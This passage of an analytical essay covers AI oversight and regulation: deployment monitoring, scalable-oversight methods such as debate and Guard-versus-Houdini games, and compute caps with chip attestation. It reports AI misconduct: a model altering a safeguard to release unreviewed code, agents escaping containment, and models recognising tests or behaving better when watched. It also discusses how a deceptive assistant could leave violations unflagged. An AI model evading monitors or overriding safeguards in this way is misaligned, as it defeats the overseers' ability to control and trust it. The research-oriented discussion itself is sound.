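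Monitoring a system in use avoids the need to stage a convincing test. OpenAI now monitors Astra for misbehaviour whenever customers use it with tools, and a similar internal system alerts staff who can stop the model's work. Real use also produces far more cases than any laboratory could. A million monitored tasks without a detected failure would put the failure rate below 0.0003% if the monitor caught every failure, or below 0.0006% if it caught only half. But monitoring finds failures only as they happen, which is too late if the failure is a loss of control.

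Developers can also make tests more like real use. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its programming tool, and replayed each conversation up to the last step. Astra then produced the ending, while another model imitated the software's responses. Monitors flagged 34 of Astra's endings as serious misbehaviour and 73 of Sol's. In one case, Astra changed a safeguard that blocked unreviewed code from going live and then tried to release the code. None of the flagged endings suggested a wider plan to cause harm.

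To check how realistic the simulations were, OpenAI asked a model to pick the original ending from each pair. The model wrongly picked Astra's simulated ending 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Even so, Astra showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records, which came from a mixture of models. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The tasks in which a model mentioned a test therefore do not explain the improvement, but Astra may have behaved better because it recognised other tests without saying so.

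Li and colleagues want developers to publish detection scores alongside safety results, so that readers can discount tests that models easily recognise. Their software works with many existing evaluations, so a regulator could ask for these scores now. However, replaying old tasks has a limit that better software won't remove, because the tasks come from work people gave to earlier models, and a more capable model may do the most harm with opportunities those models never had.

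METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes the question of whether a developer's internal agents could get away with serious harm if they tried. Answering it depends less on a model's good behaviour, because a human, who has no reason to underperform, can help by playing the part of the AI, as METR's researcher did. If the person gets past the safeguards, an equally capable model probably could too, but a failure is reassuring only about models no better at the task than that person.

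## How weaker overseers can check stronger systems

The main technical reply to the third premise is that an overseer can be far less capable than a system and still tell whether the system's work is acceptable, if checking the work is much easier than producing it. For example, checking that 83 times 97 is 8,051 is easier than starting from 8,051 and finding the two factors. A laptop can multiply two 300-digit primes in an instant, but no publicly known method would let it recover them from the product within its owner's lifetime.

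### Proofs that a computer can check

Weaker overseers can best check stronger systems in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof that no person has followed. An ordinary proof leaves some steps for readers to fill in. A proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, has to contain every step, though software fills in many of the routine ones. A program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails. The result is the same whether the author is a person or a deceptive AI system. The overseer has to trust the kernel, but it is small enough for specialists to read and to rewrite independently.

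The overseer also has to check that the theorem states the intended claim. Goldbach's conjecture, which has no known proof, holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose somebody writes it in Lean but mistakenly defines a prime as any odd number. The kernel will correctly accept an easy proof, because every even number above 2 is 1 plus another odd number, but that proof won't establish Goldbach's conjecture.

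On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten mathematical results, each with a formal proof, in a document that is 249 pages long, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). A mathematician who trusts Lean's proof-checking kernel can skip most of those pages and read only the formal theorem statements and the definitions they use.

Writing a formal proof takes extra work, but an AI system can do much of it. In September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the motion of fluids always have well-behaved solutions. The model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17, according to OpenAI's own figures, reported in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

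### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published far more mathematics than anyone could check quickly. It released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. For most results, the model used computing power equivalent to an average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*.

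The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two depended on it. The company also corrected 14 more. It says it found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

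The figure of three withdrawals out of 722 covers only errors found within a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without a Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Another mathematician could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

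If each of the 372 problems has one main result, more than 200 of those results have no formal proof. A specialist who spent two weeks checking each of these would need over eight years. The model produced each one with the equivalent of about three hours' thinking. So even if checking a proof is easier than finding it, a person may take much longer to check one than a machine takes to write it. A regulator that relied on human reviewers would have the same problem with any system that produced work this quickly.

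Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks OpenAI should have announced the formally verified manuscripts first. A regulator could go further and refuse to consider any claim without a formal proof. The developer would then have to do most of the work of making its claims checkable. This rule would be demanding but workable in mathematics.

### Why most safety claims have no proof checker

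A proof checker needs a precise statement. "This model will not help a novice make a biological weapon" is not precise enough, because nobody has defined "help" in terms of a neural network's numerical inputs and outputs. Whether an answer helps also depends on the novice, the laboratory and what is already on the internet. Even with a good definition, somebody would have to prove that the statement holds for every input a user might type.

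Developers can state some claims about the software around a model precisely. For example, they might prove that a network filter passes only messages to addresses on an approved list. This would rule out many mistakes in the filter. But if the list had included the package server that OpenAI's agents used to reach the internet, the agents could still have got out, even with a correct proof.

A regulator can therefore ask for formal proofs about parts of a system, but it needs another way to answer most questions about a frontier model's behaviour. Researchers in scalable oversight have tried to provide one by using AI systems to make the overseer's task easier.

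### Debate before a weaker judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question and a less capable judge decides which is right. Suppose they disagree about whether a 10,000-line program contains a hidden flaw. One points to a line that would let an attacker in, and the other replies that the program never runs that line. The judge can then check whether anything in the program leads to that line, without having to understand the whole program. The method depends on it being harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

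*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early experiments on debate. In the first, which used reading comprehension questions, debate often failed to make judges more accurate. By 2024 researchers had better results with more persuasive debaters, but mostly when judges could not see the text that the debaters had read. Those judges were less informed than the debaters, which is different from being less capable. When judges could see the text, debate sometimes did worse than asking them the question directly.

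Jiang and colleagues propose a more cooperative method. Two models that disagree each explain their answer, look for the exact point on which they differ, and may revise their answers. If they then agree, the judge checks the shared answer. If not, the judge has a narrower dispute to settle. On three sets of expert-level questions, weaker models acting as judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate, which is about the rate expected from guessing between a correct and an incorrect answer.

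An example shows why cooperation between models helps a weak judge. Suppose two models disagree on 100 questions, and one of them is right each time. After discussion, they agree on the right answer to 60 and the wrong answer to 20, and remain divided on 20. A judge who accepts every agreement and tosses a coin for the rest gets about 70 right. In a standard debate, where neither model may concede, the same judge would toss a coin for all 100 and get about 50 right. An excellent judge, who could settle every dispute correctly, would get all 100 right in the debate but only 80 after the cooperative discussion if she too accepted every agreement.

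The weak judge improves by relying on the models, but it cannot tell the 20 wrong agreements from the 60 right ones. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and they accept that a dishonest model threatens both methods about equally. Their result is therefore more useful to someone with an honest adviser than to a regulator that suspects deception. An accuracy of 62.1% would also be far too low for deciding whether a dangerous system may be sold.

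### Training on a weaker model's labels

Weak-to-strong training tries to use a weak overseer's judgement while the stronger system is still learning. A weak model labels thousands of answers as acceptable or unacceptable, making some mistakes, and a stronger model trains on the labels. Research from 2023 and 2024 found that the strong model sometimes becomes more accurate than the labels, despite training on their mistakes. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) call this result surprising in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*.

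One likely reason is that the strong model can already distinguish good answers from bad ones fairly well. Suppose the weak model mislabels 10% of the answers at random. Those mistakes have no pattern to learn, so the strong model learns the real distinction, which fits the other 90%. If the weak model instead labels every well-written false answer as correct, its mistakes follow a pattern, and the strong model can learn to write false answers well. An overseer who cannot follow a system's work is likely to make this second kind of mistake, because she has to judge the work by how it looks.

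Researchers can tell whether the training worked because they already have the correct answers, but a regulator would not have them for questions that only the system could answer.

### Chains of overseers

Another approach is to bridge a wide capability gap in stages. People check a model slightly more capable than the ones they already trust. Once they trust it, they use it to check a slightly more capable one, and repeat the process. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight and estimate how often it would work.

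They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch misbehaviour, and a Houdini, usually a more capable model, which tries to get away with it. They rate the players with the Elo system used in chess. If the Guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. A Guard rated 200 points below the Houdini wins about 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points below wins about 9% of the time, or 1/(1 + 10).

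Each model has a general rating and a separate rating for each role in each game. The general ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Engels and colleagues expect a model's rating in a game to stay flat until the model is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line with its general rating, and level off when it can improve no further. They checked this with a simple counting game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. More capable models did better until they played the winning strategy, which is to land on 1, 6, 11 and 16. After that, being more capable did not help.

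They then tried four games that resemble oversight more closely:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them. The villagers are Guards and the killer is the Houdini.
- In Debate, two Houdinis argue for opposite answers over three rounds, and the Guard judges.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini adds a hidden flaw to a program. The program must still pass its original tests but give a wrong result on an input the Houdini chooses, and the Guard must fail to notice.
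- In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company over five simulated months. The Guard plays the company's monitor, and another model narrates the story and decides whether the AI escaped.

A chain of overseers succeeds only if every step succeeds, so Engels and colleagues multiply the chances of success for each step. Suppose a Guard and a Houdini with the same general rating are evenly matched, and each extra point of general rating adds one point in the game. A Guard 400 points behind would succeed 9.1% of the time. Adding a model halfway between them creates two steps with a 24% chance each, which lowers the overall chance of success to 5.8%.

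Now suppose the rules favour Guards so much that a Guard beats a Houdini with the same general rating 91% of the time. Against a Houdini rated 400 points higher, the Guard succeeds half the time. Adding a model halfway between the two raises the chance of success to 76% for each step and 58% for the whole chain. With three equal steps, the chance for the whole chain falls to 56%. In this example, a chain helps only when the rules favour the overseer, and adding too many steps reduces the benefit.

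The table shows how both roles changed as models became more capable. It also gives the estimated success of the best chain when the final Houdini's general rating is 400 points above the first Guard's.

| Game | Houdini's performance | Guard's performance | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Improves | Improves faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Stays about the same | Improves | 51.7% |
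| Backdoor Code | Improves quickly | Improves slowly | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stays about the same | Improves | 9.4% |

Three of these estimates are close to the 9% that a chess player would expect to score against an opponent rated 400 points higher. The Debate estimate, 51.7%, is barely above the 50% a judge would get by choosing at random, so the judge adds almost nothing. In Wargames, the overseer gains more than the attacker from each improvement but still usually loses, presumably because the attacker starts so far ahead.

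The general ratings of the models tested spanned only 274 points, so the estimates for a 400-point gap assume that the trends continue beyond the data. The strongest model was a version of ChatGPT-4o from early 2025, which is far less capable than the models of late 2026.

### What the games can tell a regulator

Engels and colleagues measured oversight in numbers partly because other dangerous industries measure risk that way. They cite an American safety standard that says a nuclear reactor's core should be damaged less than once in 10,000 years of operation. The four games gave no evidence that a chain of AI overseers could come near that standard across a wide gap in capability.

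But the percentages do not estimate how often oversight of a real system would fail. The researchers told the Houdinis to misbehave, and a model that can write a good story about escaping may be unable to escape. Many of the hidden flaws in Backdoor Code would have been obvious to a human. The scoring in that game also counts missed flaws but not false alarms. A Guard that called every program suspicious would therefore always win, while a regulator that did the same would have to refuse every system.

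The games are more informative about which kinds of oversight hold up as models improve. Engels and colleagues recommend arrangements in which the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from each improvement than the attacker does. In Backdoor Code, the attacker gained more, because more capable models were better at adding flaws that worked. Once a flaw worked, however, they were no better at hiding it from the Guard, which is encouraging because better hiding would have been a worse sign for inspectors. A regulator could ask developers to repeat such games with their own models and monitors, and to report whether the monitors are falling behind.

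The regulator should also ask how often a developer takes the risk. Suppose each new generation of models carries a 10% chance that oversight fails permanently. After seven generations, oversight is more likely than not to have failed. Seven generations take seven years at one a year, but just over two years at one every four months.

### People supervising agents

Much oversight still depends on a person who watches the system work and can stop it, as the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. People can do this at several levels. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) give the example of a hospital that uses AI to read scans. A radiologist corrects mistakes in one patient's report, a developer watches for declining accuracy across many patients, and a compliance officer can require the developer to retrain the system. Gaube and colleagues warn that human overseers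 can miss errors or add their own. Overseers may also be responsible for preventing harm without having the power to do so, which gives everyone else an illusion of control.

The radiologist can look at the scan herself, but someone supervising an agent has to follow its reasoning, its plans, the tools it uses and the changes it makes, often faster than a person can read. OpenAI's agents exchanged 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, before and during the Hugging Face attack. At 30 seconds each, one person would have needed about 580 hours, or more than 14 working weeks, to read them.

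Many agents ask for permission before they act, but people who keep approving requests tend to stop reading them carefully. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes this "approval fatigue" and the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. If an agent makes 200 requests a day and one in 10,000 is harmful, its supervisor has to catch one harmful request about every ten working weeks, among thousands of harmless ones.

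Experts take shortcuts too. In research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. In the Backdoor Code game, every working flaw was in a program that passed its tests. Supervisors may also lose the skills they need, a problem Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As a machine does more, its operator gets less practice and is less prepared to take over when it fails.

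Mitchell and colleagues rely on other people's studies and do not measure how many harmful actions supervisors miss. Two of the three work at Hugging Face. They think better design would help, for example by making people pause at important decisions, rotating staff before they tire and giving them practice without the system. These measures should make supervisors more attentive, but they would not let one person read 70,000 messages in a week.

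Checking records afterwards gives people more time, but it cannot undo damage already done. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft helped fund, conclude that supervision after the event becomes ineffective for managing the risks of autonomous AI. They want regulators to play a more active role while systems are in use.

### Regulators with AI assistants

Regulators could cope with the speed and volume by using AI to supervise AI, much as Hugging Face used a model to analyse the July attack. Developers have for years planned to do this on a larger scale. Engels and colleagues recount that OpenAI set out in 2023 to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability that would help evaluate more capable models.

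Suppose an agency must monitor 100,000 actions by AI agents each day, ten of which are harmful, and its staff have time to examine 1,000. If they choose at random, they will find one harmful action every ten days on average. If an AI assistant picks out the 1,000 most suspicious actions and these include nine of the ten harmful ones, the staff can find nine a day. That is 90 times as many, even though 991 of the actions the assistant picked are harmless.

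The other harmful action is among the 99,000 that the assistant did not flag. If the staff examined another 1,000 of those at random, they would have about a 1% chance of finding it. The agency is trusting the assistant about nearly everything its staff do not read. A deceptive assistant could flag minor violations and leave the worst one unflagged.

Even an honest assistant might miss a problem in a stronger system's work, because AI models learn from much of the same material and may have the same blind spots. The models that Li and colleagues tested, for example, shared a tendency to find Claude's conversations realistic. A second assistant from another company would catch some of the first one's mistakes, but not the ones both make.

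The agency could test its assistant by planting violations among the real records. If the assistant caught all 300, the 3/n rule would put its miss rate below about 1%. But this estimate applies only to the kinds of violation the staff thought of planting, and only if the assistant did not recognise the planted ones. The agency could use an older model with a long record of honest work, but that model would be further behind the systems it was checking. The most capable assistants would probably come from the companies the agency supervises, and the assistants' safeguards might block the work, as they did for Hugging Face.

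The agency would not have to trust its assistant as much if the assistant had to give evidence that a person could check. A mathematician who is told that a particular line of a proof contains a sign error can check that line without reading the whole proof. A regulator can do the same when an assistant points to a flaw in a program or an entry in a log. But if the assistant reports that it found nothing wrong, the regulator has no particular line to check. Unless that report comes with a formal proof, the regulator should give it much less weight than a report of a specific problem.

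## Limits on computing power and on the pace of development

A model that recognises a test can change its answers, but not the amount of computation used to train it. Rules on computing power, or compute, therefore avoid the problem described in the third premise, because an inspector only has to count operations or chips, or measure electricity use. But developers can train more capable models with the same amount of compute every year, so a limit that is low enough now may be too high later.

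### Why computing power is the usual candidate

Anyone who knows a language model's size and how much text it trained on can estimate its training compute. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, uses a rule of thumb that multiplies six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

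An inspector can also use the hardware to calculate the minimum time a computation would take. An H100, the Nvidia chip researchers use as a yardstick, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second. A data centre with 10,000 of them would need at least 12 days for 10^25 operations, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed.

Very few companies can make such chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory they need, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. A regulator with access to those companies could follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre. Chips already sold are harder to find. Researchers at Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, but the large data centres they located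 hold only about 15% of the total.

Large data centres are recognisable from space. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. At 1,000 chips the cooling looks like a hotel's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test on satellite images, a program found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten add that inspectors can't rule out the existence of a deliberately hidden site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

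### Thresholds and caps

The mildest rules impose duties on a developer whose training run passes a computing threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities", and it places additional duties on the model's provider, such as supplying technical documentation. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), every existing regime of this kind counts the computation used to train a model but not the computation used to run it.

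A hard cap forbids training above a set limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements, four of which specify a cap. One sets it at 10^24 operations, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. The right cap depends on what models trained at each level could do, which can't be learned by counting chips.

One of the caps at 10^27 comes from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. In *How to not build AGI*, the policy chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, he also proposes limiting how fast a system can run to 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at full speed. Developers would have to report any model above 10^25 operations in training or 10^18 a second in use, at first through good-faith quarterly estimates.

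Aguirre's cap covers all the computation behind an output. Under the rules in Keep the Future Human's *Compute accounting technical details*, the total for a model trained on a larger model's output, a technique called distillation, includes the larger model's total. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^26 operations to train a large model, then uses another 10^25 to train a small one on its output. The small model's total is 8.1 × 10^26, so training it with a further 2 × 10^26 would break the cap. But models that a company tries and discards do not count towards the total of the one it keeps, so it could train ten models just under the cap and keep the best, though it would have to report all ten.

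### Chip tracking and attestation

Aguirre would enforce the caps partly through the chips. Many phones already refuse to run unapproved operating systems, and he thinks AI chips could have similar locks. A chip could have a known location and connect only to other chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. It could also stop after a set number of operations until a regulator sent a new permission, so the regulator could in effect switch a model off by withholding permission.

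Attestation is a way to prove what hardware has run. The chip produces a cryptographic record of the code, data and amount of computation used to produce a model. An inspector can check that the record is genuine, ideally without seeing the data. This would expose a developer that had trained on twice as many chips as it declared, but it would not show whether the resulting model was dangerous.

Aguirre says that the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, is more cautious and says that monitoring methods have to get beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by states. Both may be right, since a safeguard that stops a company might not stop a government that owns the data centre. Regulators could also use older methods, such as stationing inspectors and cameras in data centres, or repeating part of a declared training run to see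 whether the results match. They could cut the power to a data centre if these checks did not satisfy them.

### How quickly thresholds go out of date

Developers need less computation each year to reach the same level of ability, because they find better algorithms and data. If a capability takes C operations today and the requirement falls by a factor of a each year, after t years it takes C/a^t. At a factor of 3, a capability that took 10^26 operations takes about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later. At a factor of 6, it takes about 2.8 × 10^24, well below the EU's threshold.

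Estimates of this factor vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an analysis of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year, with a 95% interval from about 1.8 to 6.3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates 6. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* surveys estimates from about 1.1 to 300, and its author's best guess is 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. At the high end, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at how much less computing power later models need to match earlier ones. The institute is a research group that favours halting advanced AI.

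| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis | Operations needed after two years for what took 10^26 | Time for the requirement to fall a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Analysis of 231 models, rounded | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4.2 years |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.6 years |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 1.0 × 10^24 | 2.0 years |
| 60× | MIRI | 2.8 × 10^22 | 1.1 years |

The calculation by Ho and colleagues shows why the estimates differ so much. They put models on a single scale of capability and assume that

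capability = k × log(training compute) + b,

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they need models of different sizes that one developer built in the same way, and they had enough data for only three such families, all from Meta. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly gain in efficiency was e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. But the three families taken separately gave 4, 5 and 20, and with statistical uncertainty the range runs from 1 to 50.

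Small developers may gain much less than these figures imply. According to an influential estimate, algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested many of the improvements on small models and could account for less than a hundredfold gain. They think most of the rest came from changes that help more as training runs grow, above all the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage over an older design was about 8-fold at one level of performance and 29-fold at a better one.

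This is reassuring for a regulator worried about someone with a few hundred hidden chips. But the experiments used tiny models, and the conclusions about large models rely on extrapolating the trend across about five orders of magnitude.

A cap might also slow the discovery of better algorithms, because researchers need computing power for experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 innovations used in two leading open models. A team with only eight H100 chips could have developed about half of them, and the inventors of the transformer used a single machine with eight older chips. However, Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest advances needed a lot of computing power to develop and validate.

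These findings are compatible, since researchers can develop an idea on one machine but may need thousands to show that it is useful. Barnett also counted only published experiments, so he missed those that failed. Still, his results suggest that a cap near 10^25 would allow enough research to make the cap obsolete.

They would do so faster if AI systems took over the research. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that full automation would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. At 8 times the speed, a hundredfold fall that would have taken 4.2 years would take about six months. This is a forecast about systems that do not yet exist, but it means that how long a threshold has lasted in the past is a poor guide to how long it will remain useful.

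### Other ways round a training limit

A developer can train a smaller model and let it work longer on each problem. *Beyond Training* gives the example of a capability that needs 10^26 training operations if the model answers at once, but perhaps only 10^24 if it reasons at length or tries many answers. Aguirre's speed limit is meant to close this loophole. But *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model at a given level of benchmark performance has dropped five- to tenfold a year, and attributes about threefold of that to better algorithms. Systems within a fixed speed limit would therefore become more capable each year.

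Osogami sees further problems with counting the computation used to run a model. Several users can run copies in parallel without knowing about one another, and an agent can save its results for another agent to use later. Aguirre's accounting would include the computation behind the saved results until a person had changed them significantly. That rule is sensible, but tracing every saved result would be much harder for an inspector than counting chips.

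Fine-tuning an existing model usually takes less than 1% of the computation that went into its initial training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A law can count the original training as well, as Aguirre would, but regulators still have to find the person doing the fine-tuning.

Developers can also spread a training run over many sites. The proposal with the cap of 10^24 operations would require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100s. At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 5 × 10^23 operations a year, so a single unmonitored cluster would need about two years to reach the cap. Twenty such clusters working together with no loss of efficiency would reach 10^25 in one year. In practice they would lose a good deal of efficiency because they have to exchange data over ordinary connections, but companies and smaller groups keep publishing ways to reduce the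 loss. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for the traffic such training produces, though he accepts that a competent adversary might hide the traffic.

Finally, models with freely available weights catch up with the leading models after some months. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months while using less training compute, perhaps partly by distillation. Suppose a leading model takes 10^26 operations to train and the law applies only above 5 × 10^25. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a follower can match the model six months later with about 4.1 × 10^25 operations, which falls below the threshold. If the follower publishes the weights, many more people can run the model, since Barnett points out that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000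 chips for training but only a few to run.

A cap on computing power that held back the leading developers would also slow their followers. Distillation helps a small model approach the performance of a larger one that already exists, so followers could not use it to get far beyond the best model anyone had trained. A threshold that only imposes duties lets the leaders continue, so it slows the followers much less.

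### Bounds on the pace

Amodei wants the industry to coordinate the pace of development, and a law could limit growth as well as size. The growth of training runs would be the easiest to limit, because the regulator would still only have to count operations. The computation used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At that rate, the largest run would grow from 10^26 operations to 1.25 × 10^28 in three years. A law that allowed only a doubling each year would hold it to 8 × 10^26.

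Such a law would slow capabilities less than these figures suggest. Researchers multiply training compute by the gain in efficiency to get "effective compute", which *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates has grown about tenfold a year. If training compute doubles in a year and efficiency rises sixfold, effective compute grows twelvefold. To limit that growth to a doubling, the law would have to shrink the largest training run by two thirds every year.

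AI would still improve a good deal under a complete freeze on training compute. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year, and better algorithms alone would have added about 0.3, so a freeze would have removed a little under half of the pace. This estimate is very uncertain, because the figure for algorithms could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5.

A law could instead limit how fast capability itself may grow, but the regulator would then have to measure it. Ho and colleagues tested on simulated data whether their capability scale would reveal a sudden doubling in the rate of progress. It usually did so within two or three months, but it also reported a speed-up 38% of the time when none had occurred. They regard a reported speed-up as a reason to investigate further, which seems right, and no regulator could fairly halt a company's work on that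 evidence alone. Developers would also have an incentive to let their models do badly on the benchmarks.

### Keeping a threshold useful

The simplest way to update an outdated threshold is to lower it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that the European Commission can revise the EU's figure without putting a new law through the full parliamentary process. Aguirre's international agency could likewise lower its cap as algorithms improved, or raise it if developers could guarantee safety. Each reduction brings more developers and smaller data centres under the rules, including university clusters and companies that pose no danger. Regulators also need to know how fast efficiency is improving, and the best estimates differ by a factor of 20.

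Several indicators should work better than one. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", and wants to test models for specific risks as well. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) would score a model by adding the logarithm of its training compute to a weighted logarithm of the compute used to run it. If the weight were one half, a model with a hundredth of the training compute would get the same score if it used 10,000 times as much compute when running. Nobody has established the right weight, and it probably varies by task.

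A regulator can also use the threshold as a filter that only decides which models to examine. Mistakes are then less serious, because a safe model above the threshold has to undergo an examination but can still go on sale, so the regulator can set the threshold low. The EU's rule is already such a filter. It presumes that models above the threshold have high capability but doesn't forbid them, and its duties can also apply to a model below the threshold that meets other conditions. But a filter only postpones the difficulty described in the last two sections, because somebody still has to examine the models it selects.

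### How much time a cap buys

How long a cap on computation can prevent dangerous models depends on how far it is set below the amount they need. If they would now need *M* times as much computation as the cap allows, and efficiency improves by a factor of *a* each year, a developer that obeys the cap can build one after log *M* / log *a* years. A threefold margin lasts a year if efficiency triples annually, and about seven months if it rises sixfold. At the same rates, a hundredfold margin lasts 4.2 years and 2.6 years, respectively.

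Barnett expects that governments will also need to restrict AI research if they want to hold development back for more than a few months. He suggests interviewing researchers regularly about their work, since few people can advance the frontier. Such restrictions would be intrusive and would do little once AI systems could do the research themselves.

One advantage of a high cap is that secret developers would take longer to exceed it. A secret site with 1,000 H100s running at full speed would need about 32 years to exceed Aguirre's limit of 10^27 operations, but less than four months to reach 10^25. If only models above 10^27 are dangerous today, such a site is no threat until the computing power needed to train a dangerous model has fallen about a hundredfold, which again takes roughly two to four years at the middle estimates. The site would become a threat later if Gundlach and colleagues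 are right about small training runs, and sooner if chips improve or the site is larger. If models trained with 10^25 operations are already dangerous, the cap is far too high and the secret site is a threat today.

To limit computing power, someone has to decide in advance how much computation is dangerous. Barnett says that nobody can know a system's capabilities before it is trained, and that governments may recognise a point of no return only after passing it. He concludes that they should act early and leave a wide margin. That is reasonable, but a wide margin also forbids many safe models. The regulator still judges models, but it judges them as a class and need not trust how any one of them behaves in a test.

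Aguirre admits that a cap on computing power, unless it is quite low, is unlikely to stop general systems powerful enough to do serious damage. Below the cap, he would also require a government-approved safety plan before training and a safety case before release for any system that is highly autonomous, general and capable. By his definitions, GPT-4 is already general and OpenAI's o3 is highly capable, so most frontier agents of late 2026 would probably meet all three criteria. The regulator could refuse a training run of 10^28 operations by counting chips, but for a run of 10^26 it would have to decide whether the developer's safety case was convincing.

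## Licences, safety cases and auditors in current laws and bills

A regulator that cannot settle the question by counting chips can require the developer to argue that its system is safe. Several bills before the US Congress in December 2026 would do this in some form. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) single out three in *The strongest AI bills yet*, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Laws already passed demand much less of developers. They also demand less of overseers, who often need to know only whether a company has published a document and followed it.

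### Who has to prove what

Suppose a regulator's experts examine a model for a month and still can't tell whether it would help a novice make a biological weapon. If the law lets the regulator stop only models it can show to be dangerous, the company may release this one. Under a law that requires the company to show its model is safe before it gets a licence, the regulator must refuse on the same evidence.

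The burden of proof matters only when the evidence is inconclusive, which may be most of the time for frontier models. Anthropic's quick biology tests had become inconclusive by February 2026. If the third premise is right, inconclusive cases will become more common as the capability gap grows. Regulators will then stop fewer dangerous models under a law that requires them to prove danger, and reject more safe models under a licensing law.

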